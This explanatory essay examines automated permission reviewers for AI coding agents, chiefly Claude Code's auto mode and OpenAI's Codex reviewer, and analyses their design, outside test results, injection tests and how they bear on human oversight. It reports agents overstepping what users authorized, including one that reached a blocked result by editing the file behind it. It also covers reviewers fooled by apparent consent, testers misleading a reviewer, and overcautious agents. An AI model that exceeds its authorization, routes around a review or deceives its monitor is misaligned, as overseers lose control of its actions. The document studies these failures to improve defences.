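| Refused, after which Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, after which Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Fixed limits handled 93% of the actions, and a model handled nearly all the rest. People now receive three requests instead of the 720 they would have received under the old system.

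### How auto mode reviews an action

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan in later releases. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default.

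Each action takes one of three routes:

1. Tools that only read, and commands that a narrow user rule allows, run immediately. Anthropic sets aside broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let almost anything skip the review.
2. Edits to files in the project folder also run immediately, because developers can inspect and undo them with version control.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewing model. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it looks again and reasons at length before deciding.

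The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages, because the agent might argue that the user had implicitly agreed. It also withholds tool results, because they may contain an injection. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a web address for validation. The reviewer doesn't see the file, but it can see that the agent is about to upload passwords and that the user never asked for this.

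Without the withheld text, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent that cancels a job called abc123 looked up the name or made it up. But when Anthropic included that text, the reviewer did worse on Anthropic's test of overeager actions, in which the agent exceeds what the user wanted while trying to help. When Anthropic withheld both that text and the user's messages, the reviewer missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

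A separate detector reads the tool results and adds a warning for the agent if one looks like an injection. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

OpenAI's reviewer checks actions at the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review* describes the sandbox's limits on files and networks as unchanged. The reviewer receives the planned action and recent context, and it can approve even a high-risk action if the user has clearly authorized it.

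### Published error rates

Anthropic first tested auto mode on 52 overeager actions from its employees' real sessions, and the reviewer missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could easily be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but accepted something that only looked like consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

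*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first outside test of auto mode, run in April 2026. The test used 128 requests to delete old files, cancel jobs and do similar chores, many of which left it unclear exactly what the agent was allowed to touch. The agent attempted 142 actions that went beyond its authority, and auto mode let 115 of them (81%) through. Of those 115, 51 were file edits, which never reach the reviewer. When the usual command was missing, the agent often got the same result by editing the file that listed the jobs or stored objects. The reviewer saw the other 91 of the 142 actions and missed 64.

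*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated these tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code and two competitors. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13 of 24 unauthorized actions, Codex's missed 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of unauthorized actions and 37% of authorized ones, so it could hardly tell the two apart on these tasks.

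| Test of auto mode | Who ran it | Dangerous or unauthorized actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real overeager actions and ordinary traffic | Anthropic | 17% | 0.4% |
| Synthetic attempts to send data out | Anthropic | 5.7% | No figure |
| The dangerous commands shown to testers | A vendor, for Anthropic | 11% | No figure |
| Synthetic attacks, after improvements | Apollo Research, with Anthropic | 7% | No figure |
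| Ambiguous chores, all actions | Ji and colleagues | 81% | 20% |
| Ambiguous chores, reviewed actions only | Ji and colleagues | 70% | 32% |
| Ambiguous chores, newer version | Yang and colleagues | 54% | 37% |

The outside figures don't contradict Anthropic's. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which is less common in ordinary work. They say their rate isn't comparable with the 17%.

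Most of the difference comes from missing information. Of the 143 unauthorized actions in Yang and colleagues' tests, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't say that other people's files were off limits. A reviewer can't enforce a rule it hasn't been told. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem applies here too, since the request looks the same whether or not the user would object to the action.

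When Yang and colleagues added one sentence stating the rule, the three reviewers missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions and also blocked fewer permitted ones. With the rule stated, the agents proposed no unauthorized actions in 384 new runs. Using stronger reviewing models gave no reliable improvement. These results are a best case, because the researchers took the added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a real user would have to think of the rule first.

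In a prompt injection test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attempts against each Claude model in auto mode succeeded, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's reviewer. But only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models without auto mode, so the test shows little about auto mode's reviewer. The attacks were also fixed in advance, and Trajectory Labs had tuned them to an older Claude model.

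Even with these weaknesses, an automated reviewer can be much better than an inattentive person. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. People blocked only 6 that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have blocked 943. Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode beats careful review, and still advises people to check important changes to live systems themselves.

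Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Small error rates over many decisions

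An error rate that sounds low for one decision can be high for a long run. Suppose, with invented figures, that the refund assistant makes 10,000 decisions a month about whether to trust something it has read, and that each has a 0.1% chance of ending in a harmful mistake. We would expect 10 mistakes. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999^10,000 ≈ 99.995%.

Suppose a gate settles 9,900 of these decisions correctly, for example by looking up claims in the record of approvals, and leaves 100 to the model. If the model's error rate stays at 0.1%, the chance of at least one mistake falls to 9.5%. The gate also makes human checking feasible. At a minute per decision, a manager would need 167 hours to check all 10,000 but less than two hours to check 100.

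The remaining decisions will probably be harder than average, however, because rules settle the easy ones first:

| Decisions left to the model | Error rate on those decisions | Expected mistakes | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 2% | 2 | 87% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 99.997% |

In the last row, all 10 expected mistakes were in the 100 hard cases from the start, so the gate prevented none of them, though it still helps the manager know where to look. A company that wants to know what its gate achieves therefore has to measure the model's error rate on the decisions the gate doesn't settle.

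The expected number of mistakes doesn't depend on whether the mistakes are independent, but the chance of at least one does. Suppose that in one month out of 100 an attacker finds wording that fools the assistant in 10% of its decisions, causing about 1,000 mistakes, and that in the other 99 months the assistant makes none. The average is still 10 mistakes a month, but a manager who audits a typical month would find none. Real attacks probably cluster like this, since attackers reuse wording that works.

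False alarms also add up. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. At Anthropic's first published rates, auto mode would block about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Most of these blocks would only require the agent to retry, but if all the actions belonged to one session, auto mode would reach its limit of 20 blocks and return control to the user less than halfway through.

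### Whether judgment weakens oversight

These records and error rates bear on a general argument about how well people can supervise agents:

1. To oversee an agent, people need evidence they can check.
2. External constraints leave such evidence: a written policy, a log of what the gate allowed, and sometimes a proof.
3. A model's judgment leaves only samples of its past decisions.
4. As work becomes more open-ended, more decisions fall to judgment.
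5. An input that misleads an agent can also mislead an overseer who reads it.

If all this is true, people will be able to check a shrinking share of agents' decisions, and adding reviewers who read the same inputs won't solve the problem.

Checkable evidence seems necessary, given what the approval records show happens without it, and it also has to cover consequences. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the command uses. Their system first runs each command in a sandbox, lists its effects for a reviewing model, and undoes them if the reviewer objects. In 102 tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8%, compared with at least 35.3% under six existing systems. The system blocked only 1% of matching harmless tasks. Auto mode was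 one of the six, but it ran with a substitute reviewing model, so the comparison is weak evidence about Anthropic's product. The method also works only for actions that software can undo, which excludes a payment to a stranger's bank account.

People don't need to check an action in advance if they can reverse it later. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API were irreversible. It used Claude to make this estimate from a limited view of each action, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where work is unusually easy to undo.

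Constraints don't always give auditors useful evidence. A rule that allows any Python program is easy to read, but an auditor can learn almost nothing from it about what the agent may do. Anthropic points out that after an injection has tricked an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized call. Strong isolation can even hide evidence. The virtual machine that contains Claude Cowork also kept companies' own security software from monitoring activity inside it. Anthropic's remedy lets administrators export logs afterwards but doesn't allow live monitoring. Someone also has to collect and review the evidence, but only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues logged or audited their agents' actions.

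People also write poor policies. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. The policies that participants wrote blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the review to a model. Unlike a hasty approval, a policy can be improved once someone notices a gap, but this result counts against assuming that written rules are better from the start.

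Learned judgment can give overseers more to check than a sample of decisions. Codex's reviewer records separate ratings for how well the user authorized an action and how risky it is. Yang and colleagues used these ratings to find a fault. After they had stated the rules, the reviewer correctly gave 76 of 84 unauthorized actions a low authorization rating, but it approved 16 of the 76 anyway, usually because it judged that the damage would be small or reversible. OpenAI could fix this with an ordinary rule that blocks any action with a low authorization rating. Separate ratings are easier to audit than a single yes or no, but they don't show why the model judged an action unauthorized, and experiments on source preferences have found that a model's stated reasons can be wrong.

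Taking more samples of last month's work also can't show an auditor how the model will handle kinds of action that work didn't include. This matters because auto mode's miss rates range from 5.7% to 81%, depending mainly on the kind of action tested.

Usage records support the claim that people have less control over open-ended work. On Anthropic's public interface, people were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. But agents have to use judgment for some decisions only because nobody wrote down a rule. That was true of most of the unauthorized actions in Yang and colleagues' tests, and one written sentence was often enough to prevent them. The share of decisions left to judgment therefore depends partly on how fully a company has written down who owns what and who may approve what. Some decisions will still require judgment, such as a coding agent's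 choice between two fixes for an unfamiliar fault.

Emails that fooled one company's model often fooled others, so an overseer that reads the same inputs as the agent may be fooled too. But an overseer that sees too little makes other mistakes. Yang and colleagues had nine models review the same actions. With the rules stated, the models missed 9% of unauthorized actions when they saw only the request and the tool calls, and 2% when they also saw tool results. The difference was greatest for cancelled jobs, where misses fell from 60% to 4%. The command to cancel a job contains only a number, and the owner's name appears in an earlier tool result. None of the tool results contained an injection, so the test measured the benefit of reading them but not the risk.

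An overseer can get much of this benefit from facts that the attacker doesn't control. Anthropic gave auto mode's reviewer information that software collects directly, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. When Apollo Research tested it again, the miss rate had fallen from 12% to 7%, and part of the improvement came on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. So the argument's fifth step holds for an overseer who relies on what the agent reads, but a company can give its overseers facts that the attacker can't change.

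### Where people put the limit

Many security researchers, including David C at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, want constraints to come first. Based on their own incidents, Anthropic's engineers similarly recommend containing the agent's environment before trying to steer its behavior. They also recommend stricter limits when users can't evaluate what the agent proposes. A developer may be able to read a shell command, but most office workers can't, so Cowork's virtual machine doesn't depend on their approval.

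Fixed external rules have a better record than learned judgment of preventing severe damage, because a network rule works the same way on the ten-thousandth action as on the first. They help less when the harmful action is of a kind the agent's job requires, such as paying a refund.

Developers expect to rely more on judgment as models improve. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI should aim for a future in which agents like Codex have the same permissions as employees, though they don't think that time has come. OpenAI also expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person. Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on its employees' hardest tasks doubled while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Agents can also be too cautious, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable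 5.2* includes advice for developers whose agents ask for unnecessary approvals.

The comparison with employees only partly supports this position. Companies trust employees to use judgment, but they also cap what each one can spend and require a second signature on large payments. When an employee approves a false claim, the mistake is limited to that employee's work, whereas a wording that fools a model can work on every copy of it at once. Models now catch more dangerous commands than hurried people do, but hurried people are a low standard.

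A third group would use judgment within fixed limits, which is roughly how Codex works. Trębacz and colleagues warn that this approach offers no guarantee. In OpenAI's tests, Codex's reviewer missed about 10% of synthetic overeager actions, and testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. The reviewer also doesn't check what happens inside the sandbox, where an agent can still rely on a false document and write a misleading report.

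Xiang and colleagues would reserve people's attention for ambiguous cases as well as risky ones, because even a perfect model can't know what a user meant but didn't say. The results on unstated rules support this approach. If an agent asks before it starts whether to delete only the user's own files, the answer gives it and its reviewer a rule they can apply to every later action. Answering that question is a better use of the user's time than approving each deletion. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how often agents would have to ask such questions.

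Reducing the requests to three in 10,000 actions would give people time to consider each one, but may not make them careful, since the testers approved many dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Each request also has to contain something people can check. For a refund, the software could show the manager the traveller's claim beside the matching entry in the record of approvals, or state that there is no entry.
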